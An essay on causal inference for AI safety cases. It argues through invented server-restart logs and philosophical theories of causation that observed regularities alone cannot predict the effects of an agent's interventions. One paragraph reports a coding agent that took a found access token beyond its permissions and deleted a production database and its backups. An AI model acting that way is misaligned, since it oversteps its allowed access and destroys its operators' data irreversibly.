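# Can observed regularities alone support predictions about what an AI system's interventions will do?

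## What is being predicted, and how can an accurate record mislead?

Many current AI systems act directly, by running commands, editing files and restarting machines, instead of leaving people to act on their answers. A safety argument is a reasoned case, based on evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. For a system that acts, this case has to include a prediction of what its actions will do. The most readily available evidence is usually a record of the past, such as a log of what human operators did and what happened afterwards. Statisticians and philosophers of causation have long debated whether such a record can support this kind of prediction by itself, mostly with medical treatments and social policies in mind. The same question arises whenever an AI system takes over a job that people used to do.

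A safety case is a structured, written argument that a system is safe, and engineers have long used them in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that a safety case must be about outcomes. Showing that the design meets a standard, or that the team ran the best available tests, is not enough. The case must also state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. In their illustrative sketch, the developer has to argue that the system has less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. Even a complete description of past events is not a claim about the probability of future ones.

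### The action and its effect

Predicting an outcome takes two steps, and they call for different knowledge.

One step is to predict which action the system will take. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions based on what it observes. An engineer can read a simple program's policy from its code, but nobody can do this reliably for a large neural network, so people infer the policy from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer about a system's decisions this way, assuming that a set of causal mechanisms can represent the system's world model, meaning its picture of how the environment responds to actions.

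The other step is to predict the action's effects. These depend on the servers, patients or markets that the action touches, and knowing the AI system better may not help at all. An evaluator can be certain that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) will restart every faulty server and still be badly wrong about how many will recover. It is also possible to know exactly what a deletion command does and not know that the agent is about to issue one.

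Both predictions seem to have failed in an incident in April 2026, if the company founder's account is right. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which offers software to rental businesses, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the production database and all the backups in nine seconds. Nobody at the company had expected the action. When asked afterwards, the agent admitted in writing that it had guessed instead of verifying, which suggests that it was also wrong about the effect. However, a model's written explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what produced that conduct.

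Much of what agents do barely raises the second problem. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. But agents now also restart servers, which changes the servers in a way that reading a log does not. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* lists restarts and rollbacks among the routine jobs that a well-built agent can take over. It also quotes an executive of one vendor, Komodor, who claims that its product resolves about 30% of cases without a human. That figure is the vendor's own, but this kind of work is realistic enough to use as an example.

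### An invented server log

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand.

A company runs many servers. When one develops a fault, an operator looks at it and decides whether to restart it. Half of all faults are minor and half are severe. Operators restart 80% of the servers with minor faults and 20% of those with severe ones, perhaps because they prefer to leave a badly broken machine alone until an engineer has seen it. Servers recover from 90% of minor faults and 30% of severe ones, whether or not they are restarted. For each fault, the log records whether the operator restarted the server and whether it recovered, but not how severe the fault was.

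A thousand faults then come out like this:

| | Restarted | Of these, recovered | Left alone | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor faults | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Severe faults | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All faults (the only row in the log) | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

Every line of the log is correct. The gap of 36 percentage points between the recovery rates of restarted servers and the others is also stable, so it will appear in next year's log if the operators carry on as before. A regularity is a stable pattern like this one in what people have observed together or in sequence, stated without any claim about what produces it. This regularity is useful because someone who hears that an operator has restarted a server should put its chance of recovery at 78%, since a restart is a sign that the fault was probably minor.

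Now the company replaces its operators with an agent that restarts every faulty server. The person writing the safety argument takes the 78% recovery rate for restarted servers from the log and predicts 780 recoveries per thousand faults. Only 600 servers will recover, 450 from the 500 minor faults and 150 from the 500 severe ones. An agent that never restarted anything would also get 600 recoveries, and so did the operators (390 with a restart and 210 without). The writer knew exactly what the agent would do, so the whole error of 180 servers comes from the predicted effect of restarting them.

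Two notations keep the quantities apart. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where somebody observed x. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes how one estimates an average of this sort: select the samples in which x has the value of interest, then average the outcome over them. P(y | do(x)), a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of y when x comes about through an intervention, a change that sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. An agent that restarts every server, whatever the fault, intervenes in this sense, because the operators' judgement no longer has any say in which servers get a restart. For the servers:

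P(recovery | restart) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Both lines use the same recovery rates, 0.9 and 0.3, but weight them differently. Minor faults make up 80% of the faults that operators chose to restart, but 50% of the faults that the agent will restart. The selection step in estimating P(y | x) builds the operators' choices into the estimate without anyone noticing.

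*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) makes the same point with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on cannot, because they are the reason it is on. The restart in the server log likewise loses its value as evidence once the agent restarts everything.

Severity is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome, so the two go together even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an everyday example, in which people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache. The association vanishes when the comparison is limited to people who drank the same amount the night before. Statisticians call an association that appears in the whole population but in none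 of its parts Yule's Association Paradox, after George Udny Yule, who wrote about it in 1903.

This mistake is just as easy to make with a policy question. Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, imagine a government that wants to know how compulsory preschool would affect high-school graduation. If better-off parents send their children to preschool more often, and those children would graduate more often anyway, comparing children who attended with children who did not will overstate the benefit. Once every child is sent to preschool, attendance no longer indicates whether the parents are better off, so the policy is similar to restarting every server.

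### A different mechanism, the same log

The 78% would be right in some companies, so the remedy is not simply to distrust it.

In a second invented company, operators restart a faulty server if its serial number is even and leave it alone otherwise. Serial numbers have nothing to do with faults. Of all faults, 42% clear up unaided, and a restart fixes about 62% of the rest, which adds 36 percentage points to the recovery rate. In a thousand faults, the operators restart 500 servers, of which 390 recover, and leave 500 alone, of which 210 recover. These are the same four totals as before, but in this company restarting does raise recovery from 42% to 78%.

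| | First company: operators favour minor faults | Second company: restarts work |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among servers the operators restarted | 78% | 78% |
| Recovery among servers they left alone | 42% | 42% |
| Recovery if an agent restarts every server | 60% | 78% |
| Recovery if an agent restarts none | 60% | 42% |

A log of restarts and recoveries contains the first two rows. The safety argument needs the last two.

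Collecting more of the same data does not help the analyst choose between 60% and 78% as the value of P(recovery | do(restart)). With 500 restarts in the log, the standard error of the 78% recovery rate is a little under two percentage points, and with 500,000 it is under a tenth of a point. But both companies' mechanisms imply the same 78% for P(recovery | restart), so estimating it more precisely gives no reason to favour one mechanism over the other.

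The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives another example of this problem. It describes two systems of equations that imply exactly the same correlations among three measured variables, including Y and Z, but an intervention on Y changes Z in only one of the systems. Pearl bases a definition on this point, which *From Dependence to Causation* quotes. He calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables alone, and causal if it cannot.

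The log is still of some use for predicting the agent's effect. An agent that restarts every server will restart the 500 in every thousand that the operators would have restarted anyway. If a restart works the same way whoever orders it, 390 of those will recover and 110 will not, so recovery under the agent must lie between 39% and 89%, whatever happens to the other 500. By the same reasoning, recovery with no restarts lies between 21% and 71%. The encyclopedia's entry on Simpson's paradox claims that when an unmeasured common cause is at work, the observed probabilities are compatible with *any* distribution of outcomes under an intervention. That is too strong for the server log, which rules out recovery rates outside these ranges. But the ranges overlap so widely that restarting could help a great deal, do nothing or do harm.

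If the first company's log included a column for severity, it would show 90% recovery among minor faults and 30% among severe ones, with or without a restart, and the apparent benefit of restarting would disappear. To get from these rates to the correct 60%, however, the analyst must also assume that severity was the only thing that influenced both the operators' decisions and the outcome. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, experienced operators restart more often and also do other useful things to the machine. No column in the log can guarantee that all such factors have been accounted for, and Lattimore and Ong state that there is no test for confounding in observational data.

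In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as better than people at going through logs and traces. But he finds that they still struggle to separate causation from correlation when they look for the root cause of a real failure. In the server example, at least, even a perfect reader of the log could not separate the two from the log alone.

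### What a prediction can rest on

Someone making the safety argument could assume that the observed regularity will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out a view, going back to David Hume, that causation is nothing more than patterns of this sort, with no hidden power behind them. For the servers, projecting the regularity gives 78%, which is correct for only one of the two companies.

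Or the author could ask for an experiment. For a month, the operators would toss a coin to choose the action for each faulty server, then record whether it recovered. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on severity, minor faults will make up about half of each group. In the first company about 60% of each group will recover, and in the second the gap between 78% and 42% will remain. Lattimore and Ong stress that random assignment breaks the link between the action and *every* hidden common influence, including those nobody has thought of. The drawbacks are that about half the servers get the worse treatment during the trial, and that the result comes from that month's servers and faults, which may not resemble next year's.

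The remaining basis for prediction is a structural causal model, a set of equations that states how each variable depends on its direct causes and on unobserved factors. An analyst can use the model to calculate the effect of an action nobody has tried by replacing the equation for that action and leaving the others unchanged. The analyst still has to justify the equations with something other than the log, because the log fits either company's equations equally well.

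All of these can support the first prediction as well as the second. A developer may expect that an agent won't delete any databases because it never has, because it deleted none in tests designed to provoke deletion, or because a model of how it makes decisions implies that it won't.

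## Can regularities alone tell actions that work from actions that do not?

In one of the two invented companies, restarting a server does nothing, yet the company's log contains a strong and stable link between restarts and recoveries. Anyone who thinks causation is only regularity has to explain why this regularity isn't causal. Philosophers have worked on that problem since David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739, and their answers have become much more elaborate.

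### Which regularities are causal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on regularity theories reconstructs Hume's theory as three conditions, though it warns that scholars dispute whether Hume held it. One event causes another if the two are adjacent in space and time, the cause comes first, and an event like the effect immediately follows every event like the cause. Hume called this last pattern "constant conjunction". He wrote that necessity "exists in the minds, not in objects". He thought that people who have seen enough cases form a habit of expecting the second event when they see the first, and that they mistake this habit for a tie between the events.

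On this theory, once we have found a constant conjunction, we can predict the second event whenever we observe the first. But the theory counts some regularities as causal when they are not. Cocks regularly crow before dawn, yet nobody thinks that silencing them would delay the sunrise. The theory also excludes some causes that act only once. A giant meteor presumably killed off the dinosaurs, but another could not do so because they are already extinct, so the case belongs to no regularity. Anyone who has to predict a kind of disaster that has never happened similarly has no regularity to rely on.

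John Stuart Mill made two changes in 1843. He took the cause to be the whole set of conditions, some present and some absent, that together suffice for the effect, and he required the regularity to be a law of nature. This second change excludes the regularity between cock-crow and sunrise as a mere accident. Mill could not use hidden powers to explain what makes a regularity a law without giving up the theory, so he looked at how regularities fit together. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis later developed this idea into the best-system account. Suppose someone knows every particular fact in the history of the world and wants to organise these facts as a deductive system. Adding axioms can make the system more informative, but it also makes it less simple. The laws are the generalisations that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and informativeness, or to all such systems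 if several tie. The cock-crow regularity adds nothing to a system that already includes the motion of the Earth. The encyclopedia notes a worry that the right balance seems to depend partly on how people like to organise what they know.

J. L. Mackie worked out the structure of Mill's sets of conditions, using the example of a house that burns down. A short circuit will do it, given oxygen and no sprinkler. So will an arsonist with petrol, again given oxygen. Written as a regularity:

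(short circuit and oxygen and no sprinkler) or (arsonist and petrol and oxygen) or … ↔ fire

The short circuit is not sufficient by itself, but it is needed to make its cluster sufficient. The cluster is not necessary, because another cluster could have burned the house down. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. This is an improvement for anyone who works with logs, because most short circuits don't burn anything down and most useful actions sometimes fail. A restart that works 78% of the time could still be a cause of recovery in Mackie's sense if the other members of its cluster are usually, but not always, present.

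Joint effects of a common cause are harder to deal with. At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London go home. Mackie saw that his theory made the hooters a cause of the Londoners' departure. If the hooters sound and only the hour could have set them off, it must be five o'clock, which is sufficient, together with the other conditions in London, for the workers to leave. Yet cutting the power to the hooters would not keep anyone in London at work. The restarts in the log are like the hooters, because a minor fault makes both a restart and a recovery more likely.

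Mackie responded by adding a requirement of causal priority. As a first approximation, one event is causally prior to another if an agent could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. This separates the hooters from the clock, but only by using information about what would happen if somebody acted, which a log of regularities leaves out. Mackie's final definition did not refer to agents, and he did not think it succeeded.

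Direction is also a problem. The double arrow in Mackie's formula runs both ways, so someone who sees the fire can infer that one of the clusters was present. If there is only one cluster, cause and effect are interchangeable in the formula. Hume could tell them apart by their order in time, but that would rule out simultaneous and backward causation by definition. Direction matters to anyone who wants to act, because bringing about an effect does not bring about its cause.

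### Cartwright's argument from strategies

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, begins with a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. According to the letter, the company's policyholders live longer on average than people insured by commercial insurers, but buying a policy would not make anybody live longer. Her other example comes from canal-building in Central America, where spraying oil on the swamps was a good way to stop malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets was useless. She takes it to be a fact that some strategies work and others do not, whatever anyone believes or wants, and asks what features of the world this fact depends on.

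She distinguishes two kinds of law. Laws of association describe how often two things occur together. Causal laws, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, describe what brings about what. If laws of association were enough, the obvious test of whether a strategy S is effective for a goal G would be whether P(G | S) is greater than P(G). But buying a TIAA life insurance policy passes this test for the goal of living longer, even though buying one doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

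Good strategies can also fail it. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more strongly, and that smokers happen to exercise much more than other people. Cartwright gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Say that 90% of smokers exercise and only 10% of non-smokers do:

| Rate of heart disease | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
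| People who do not | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 13% | 27.5% |

Smoking is worse in both groups but looks protective in the population as a whole. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population reverses in every subgroup. Cartwright claims that every apparent case of a cause lowering the probability of its effect works this way, including one by Wesley Salmon. Salmon imagined drawing a piece of uranium or polonium at random and placing it by a Geiger counter. The uranium gives a high count with probability 0.1 and the polonium with probability 0.9, so drawing the uranium lowers the probability of a high count from the average of 0.5 to 0.1. The uranium still causes the high count when one follows, and it only seems to lower the probability because drawing it means the polonium is absent.

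The remedy is to compare like with like. Under Cartwright's condition, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every group of cases that are alike in all the *other* causes of E. To judge the effect of smoking, an analyst would compare smokers with non-smokers among people who exercise, and again among people who do not. The analyst should not hold fixed anything through which C causes E, since that would hide the effect.

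The requirement that this hold in "every situation" is strong. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright answers that the cause of death here is acid *without alkali*. Similarly, if a restart fixed servers with full memory but permanently disabled servers with failing disks, a restart as such would not count as a cause of recovery, though it might raise the average recovery rate. Someone writing a safety argument would want to know about the harm to servers with failing disks.

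For strategies she does use an average. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the possible combinations of the other causes of G, then S is an effective strategy when

Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ) > Σ P(G | Kⱼ) × P(Kⱼ)

In the company whose operators favour minor faults, severity is the only other cause of recovery. The left side is then the same sum that gave P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.60 earlier. The right side is also 0.60, so restarting is not an effective strategy.

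So far the formula poses no problem for a believer in regularities, since every number in it is an ordinary probability that people can estimate from frequencies. Cartwright counts this as an advantage. Her argument depends on which factors belong on the list of Ks. The graduate school of the University of California at Berkeley was once accused of discriminating against women, whom it rejected at a higher rate than men. When statisticians split the figures by department, the difference disappeared in most of the 85 departments, because women tended to apply to the departments that rejected most of their applicants. This seems to clear the university, but nobody would have accepted the same result as a defence if the applicants had been split by their skill at roller skating. People accept the split by department because they already believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejections.

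Suppose that the log of the company where restarts work has a third column, which records whether the server had free memory one minute after the operator's decision. A restart frees the memory in 80% of cases, and without a restart the memory clears in 20%. Servers with free memory recover 90% of the time and the others 30%. A thousand faults then give the same counts as the other company's table of minor and severe faults, with "free memory" in place of "minor". An analyst who holds this column fixed will conclude that restarts are useless, although they raise recovery from 42% to 78%. The same calculation on the same numbers was right for the other company because severity influences whether a server is restarted, while free memory is a result of the restart.

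Cartwright concludes that telling effective strategies from ineffective ones requires accepting that causal laws exist, because without them there is no general procedure for choosing which factors to hold fixed.

The argument is not watertight. In the memory example a time stamp would be enough, because severity comes before the restart and the memory clears after it, and Hume's theory includes time order. The roller-skating example is also weaker than it looks, because one could object that an irrelevant factor has no true correlation with admissions, only an accidental one in a finite sample. Cartwright replies that such correlations can be stable over time and pass any statistical test. But if skating really did correlate with both sex and rejection year after year, most people would start to suspect a causal connection somewhere. They would still have to find out which connection it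 was before they knew whether to hold skating fixed, and that part of the argument stands.

### Mechanisms, pruned regularities and independent noise

Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, defends a Humean view within Cartwright's own framework of objective probabilities. He argues that effective strategies make sense in terms of an idea from her later work, the nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts that behaves regularly when it runs. The malaria case is a good example. Mosquito larvae breathe at the water's surface, a film of oil suffocates them, and without mosquitoes the parasite does not pass from person to person. Describing this arrangement makes it clear why oil works and burying blankets does not, and Hoefer sees no need for causal laws as a further basic ingredient of the world.

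The obvious objection is that "suffocates" is a causal word. A Humean has to hold that suffocation also reduces to regularities among smaller parts, and that any causal word used to describe those parts reduces in the same way. This position is consistent, but the Humean still has to sort causal from accidental regularities at the smaller scale. As for the probabilities, Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, argues that all actual events together fix the objective chances. He adds that this does not commit him to a Humean view of laws or of causation.

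Other philosophers have gone back to Mackie's formula and tried to repair it. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, build on Michael Baumgartner's idea that a regularity must not contain anything redundant. For the London workers, start with a list of three sufficient conditions:

- it is five o'clock;
- there is a fire drill in London;
- the Manchester hooters sound with nothing but the hour to set them off.

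The hooters are redundant, because whenever they sound for that reason it is five o'clock anyway. The clock can't be struck out instead, as long as on at least one day without a drill an engineer was testing the Manchester hooters at five and the Londoners went home as usual. Something other than the hour could have set off the hooters that day, so a list that kept the hooters and dropped the clock would not cover the Londoners' departure. We can therefore keep the clock and remove the hooters without appealing to powers or to what an agent could prevent.

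This answer to the problem of joint effects depends on the history being varied enough. If no such day ever occurred, the two lists would fit the facts equally well. Baumgartner also assumes that every type of effect has at least two alternative causes, which gives the regularity a direction. Five o'clock is enough for the Londoners to leave, but their leaving implies only that it is five o'clock *or* that there is a drill. Andreas and Günther think this assumption is probably true of the actual world, but they want a theory that also works where an event has only one possible cause. In their version, a cause is roughly an abnormal event from which one can infer the effect by following the pruned regularities forwards.

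According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have since shown that Baumgartner's theory cannot both reduce causation to regularities and apply to the cases that philosophers commonly discuss, and that their own theory inherits this problem. They have also worked out an openly non-reductive version, in which the laws have a causal direction from the start. That version may well be the better theory of causation, but it is less useful as a reply to Cartwright, who would say that such laws are what she was asking for.

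Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, notes that epidemiologists and economists draw causal conclusions from correlations, apparently with some success, and asks what causation must be for this to work. In his example, anxiety and body weight each correlate with high blood pressure but not with each other. Researchers infer that anxiety and weight each influence blood pressure, since most other arrangements, such as blood pressure influencing both of them, would have made the two correlate. They are assuming that two quantities correlate if and only if one causes the other or they share a cause. With rich enough data, researchers can often use this assumption to recover an entire causal order.

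This challenges the last step of Cartwright's argument. She thought nobody could derive causal laws from laws of association mainly because every attempt had failed, but she was writing before most of these methods existed. Papineau once held that causal order is just a pattern of correlations.

He now rejects this, mainly because of an example by Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself carries a risk of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced exactly, the pill would not correlate with thrombosis, even though it affected the risk along two routes. An exact balance is so unlikely that a working researcher can ignore it, though approximate balances are common enough to mislead people with small samples. But anyone who claims that causation is just correlation has to say that the exactly balanced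 case is impossible, when it is plainly possible.

Papineau's own proposal is that causes are what come earlier in a certain kind of system of laws. For weight W, anxiety A and hypertension H:

W = e₁

A = e₂

H = aW + bA + e₃

The e terms stand for all the small influences that the study leaves out. Algebra alone does not show which variables are causes, because we can rearrange the equations so that weight and anxiety depend on hypertension, and the rearranged equations allow exactly the same values. But if the original e terms vary independently of each other, the new ones do not, because each is a mixture of the original terms. The causal order is the one in which the e terms are independent.

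He describes this as a return to a regularity theory, with laws that have a direction, and he stays neutral on whether laws are Humean patterns or something stronger. The theory has a gap because, as he admits, one can sometimes contrive equations with independent e terms that run against the real causal order. He sketches reasons for dismissing these equations, for instance that some are not genuine laws, and leaves the full treatment to a forthcoming book.

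Even if the theory is right, using it takes more than a table of correlations. The inference about anxiety assumes that the study includes every common cause of the quantities in it. If social class made people both anxious and hypertensive, the same correlations would appear even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure. Papineau also denies that people's actions generally escape this problem. His example is a parent's choice of an expensive school, which household wealth confounds much as it confounds preschool attendance. He therefore does not think that theories based on interventions, such as James Woodward's, explain causation in terms of action.

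### The whole history and the part someone has seen

Two claims are easy to confuse because both are expressed by saying that there are "only regularities". The first is that causal facts are nothing more than the regularities in the entire history of the world. The second is that an observer can predict what an action will do from recorded regularities alone. A safety argument based only on a log depends on the second claim, which does not follow from the first.

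The two invented companies have identical logs of restarts and recoveries, but restarting has different effects in each, which refutes the claim about inference for logs of that kind. A Humean can accept this because the companies' histories differ in regularities that nobody wrote down, such as whether operators went by severity or by serial number. The particular facts to which Andreas and Günther reduce causation run from the most distant past to the farthest future. So a Humean can hold that regularities determine what causes what and still deny that last year's log is enough to predict what the agent's restarts will do.

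Cartwright says that two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in their causal laws, which a Humean must reject. But nobody could tell from any record which of two such worlds they were in. If the worlds match in every event, past and future, they also match in what happens after each restart the agent performs. They could differ only in what would happen after restarts that never take place. This difference matters for comparing the agent with an alternative the company never tries, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast of 780 recoveries comes true.

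The same distinction applies to Papineau's claim that plain correlations are adequate for predicting what will follow an action, and fail only as a guide to choosing one. Even if a gene caused both smoking and cancer, smokers would still get more cancer. The claim is right about the correlation that holds among the cases being predicted. Once the agent restarts everything, the recovery rate among restarted servers will be 60%, and someone who knew this could predict recovery without any theory of causes. But the only rate available for the safety argument is the 78% from before the agent arrived.

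*The Tension in Humeanism* uses this difference between the whole of history and a part of it to object to Humeanism. If laws are patterns in the whole of history, only someone who could see all of it would fully know them, and that person would not need their guidance. Laws are supposed to guide people who have seen only a fragment of the past and so do not know them. A Humean who says that the log is too small a sample of history to fix the causal facts might therefore seem to imply that nobody can know those facts.

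*How to be Humean* gives the natural reply that believing in a law means having a belief about the larger pattern, which people form on partial evidence and give up if the evidence turns against it. Dorst (2018), in *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, goes further and designs a best-system account around why creatures like us want to discover laws. This seems a fair answer to the objection. But it implies that every such belief goes beyond what anyone has observed, so it does not support the idea that the record is enough by itself. Cartwright's side has the same problem. An analyst can believe that there are causal laws without knowing which ones hold, and in the Berkeley case she has to rely on what people already knew about crowded departments.

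A Humean who distrusts the log can ask for an experiment without believing in hidden powers, because experimenters and their coin tosses are also part of the world's history. If coin tosses decided which servers got a restart for a month, about half of the severely faulty servers would get one instead of a fifth, which would add cases that the operators rarely produce.

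## When does an AI system's action count as an intervention?

An agent that restarts every faulty server takes the decision away from the operators, so its restarts are interventions. But a company would more likely want an agent that looks at each fault and restarts only some of the servers. Its choices would then depend on the faults, much as the operators' choices did. We need a more exact definition than "a change that sets a variable from outside" to decide whether these restarts are also interventions. The philosopher James Woodward gives one in his theory of causation.

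### Woodward's conditions

Woodward thinks that, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The intervention only has to be possible in principle. Woodward counts the moon's pull as a cause of the tides, although nobody can alter it, because we can calculate from Newton's theory what the tides would do if the pull changed.

Baumgartner's *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* quotes the full definition from Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*. The definition adds that one may have to hold other variables fixed while changing X. This addition handles Hesslow's example of birth control pills. If the pill's two opposite effects on thrombosis cancelled exactly, giving it to women would leave their overall risk unchanged, but giving it while holding pregnancy status fixed would reveal the direct effect.

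Let I be whatever sets X, such as a coin toss, an experimenter's decision or an agent's decision. The book lists four conditions for I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y.

An action I counts as an intervention on a variable X only if I causes X. If an engineer sends a restart command to a frozen server and the command has no effect, the engineer has not intervened on whether the server restarts, so its failure to recover is not evidence about the effects of restarting.

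The intervention variable I must act as a switch, so that X depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes. Suppose a company tosses a coin for each fault to decide whether to restart the server, but lets operators overrule the coin whenever a fault looks too severe for a restart. Severity then still affects which servers are restarted.

Any effect of I on Y must go through X. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives the example of a drug trial in which patients find out who is getting the drug. If hope alone helps the treated patients, more of them will recover even if the drug is useless. Similarly, operators might divert traffic from a server before they restart it, and the lighter load, rather than the restart, might let it recover.

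Finally, I must be statistically independent of every cause of Y that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. A trial fails this condition if the experimenter gives the drug to the healthier patients. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the death of the bacteria will also correlate with the experimenter's choice, but this doesn't violate the condition because it is part of how the drug works. The first company's operators violated the condition by favouring minor faults.

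Under these conditions, an intervention doesn't have to be carried out by a person. A power cut that restarted half the servers in a data centre, regardless of their state, would qualify if it affected them in no other way.

### Invariance

Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions that change the variables it relates. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is invariant because it still holds when someone heats a gas in a sealed container, so they can use it to work out how much the pressure will rise. Woodward contrasts this with the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. That claim would have stayed true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in Clinton's pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

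Almost any regularity is stable under some changes, so a pattern that has lasted for years in a log may still not hold under an intervention. The gap of 36 percentage points in the first company's log might survive new hardware, new data centres and ten more years of operation, but these are all background changes. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing whether the gap survives when something other than the operators' judgement decides which servers get a restart. More years of ordinary operation can't show this, because the operators would still be making those decisions.

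Passing the test may still not be enough for a prediction. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, agree that a relation that holds while interventions vary its causes is a causal law, and Cartwright has proved this from a set of axioms about causal laws. But they point out that causal laws depend on underlying arrangements. A pound coin gets a bag of crisps out of a British vending machine but jams a similar-looking American one. Economists such as Robert Lucas have argued that a new policy often changes the arrangement it relies on, because people who expect the policy behave differently. Something similar could happen in the second company, where restarts do work, but perhaps only because neighbouring servers take over the load in the meantime. An agent that restarted everything during a large outage would use up this spare capacity, and the restarts might stop working.

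### Two objections and an alternative

Woodward's conditions for an intervention use causal terms, so defining causation through interventions seems circular. He accepts that his theory does not reduce causation to anything else, and says it was never meant to, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To check that a coin toss is an intervention on restarts, an analyst has to know that the coin determines who gets a restart and is unrelated to the other causes of recovery. The analyst does not need to know whether restarts cause recovery. Woodward argues that if people could not identify an intervention without already knowing its effect, they could never learn about causes from experiments, which they plainly can.

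According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward's theory implies that a gardener who fails to water a plant can cause its death, whereas theories that require a cause to pass on energy or momentum imply that the gardener cannot. Woodward's answer seems more useful for a safety argument, since an agent can do damage by leaving a server alone.

Baumgartner, whose work on regularities Andreas and Günther built on, thinks the definitions are informative but impossible to finish applying. By Woodward's definition, the coin causes the restarts only if there is a possible intervention on the coin that changes them. To establish that something is an intervention on the coin, we need another intervention on whatever sets the coin, and so on without end. He concludes that methods for discovering causes need a different foundation, which could be a primitive notion of cause or one defined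 through regularities. His argument is stronger against Woodward's definition than against experiments. A company can stop at the coin because everyone already believes that a server's state doesn't affect coin tosses. But that is a causal belief, which the company must hold before it runs the experiment.

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid circularity by defining causation in terms of agency. In their theory, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They thought children learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any concept of cause, much as they learn what red looks like from examples.

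An AI agent's action doesn't count as an intervention just because the agent chose it, though this theory might suggest that it does. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure and then freely sets the dial of a barometer to match. Low readings will still go with storms, even though moving the dial doesn't affect the weather. Menzies and Price could add that the choice must be unrelated to the pressure, but then the choice's independence, rather than its freedom, would make the action an intervention.

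In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) gives up trying to reduce causation to agency and instead tries to explain why creatures that act on the world came to think in causal terms. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that agency can't fully explain that either. Even if Price is right about where causal thinking comes from, it doesn't follow that an agent's choices are interventions.

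### An agent that selects its cases

Like the experimenter who looks up the pressure first, most deployed agents choose their actions based on inputs, such as error messages or medical notes, that are often related to the outcome in ways that don't go through the action. Agents are usually deployed to respond to such inputs, but doing so means that their ordinary actions fail the independence condition.

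Suppose the first company, where restarts do nothing, installs an agent that sees how severe each fault is and restarts only the servers with minor faults. The last row of this table shows what would happen if each restart depended on a fair coin flip instead. Each row covers a thousand faults.

| Who decides | Restarted | Of these, recovered | Left alone | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
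| Operators | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |
| Agent that sees severity | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Fair coin | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

The agent's track record shows 90% recovery after a restart and 30% without one. The gap has grown from 36 points to 60, although restarts are still useless, because the agent separates minor faults from severe ones perfectly and the operators did so imperfectly. The better an agent is at telling them apart, the more its record will overstate the effect of its restarts. If it restarted only the severe faults, the rates would be reversed and restarts would look harmful.

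An AI agent's inputs are often easier to record than a human operator's impressions, so the company could add fault severity to the log. That would not be enough for this agent, because it restarts every server with a minor fault and no server with a severe one. Its log therefore has no servers with equally severe faults that were treated differently. The human operators were less consistent. They restarted 100 servers with severe faults and left 400 alone, so the company can at least compare those two groups.

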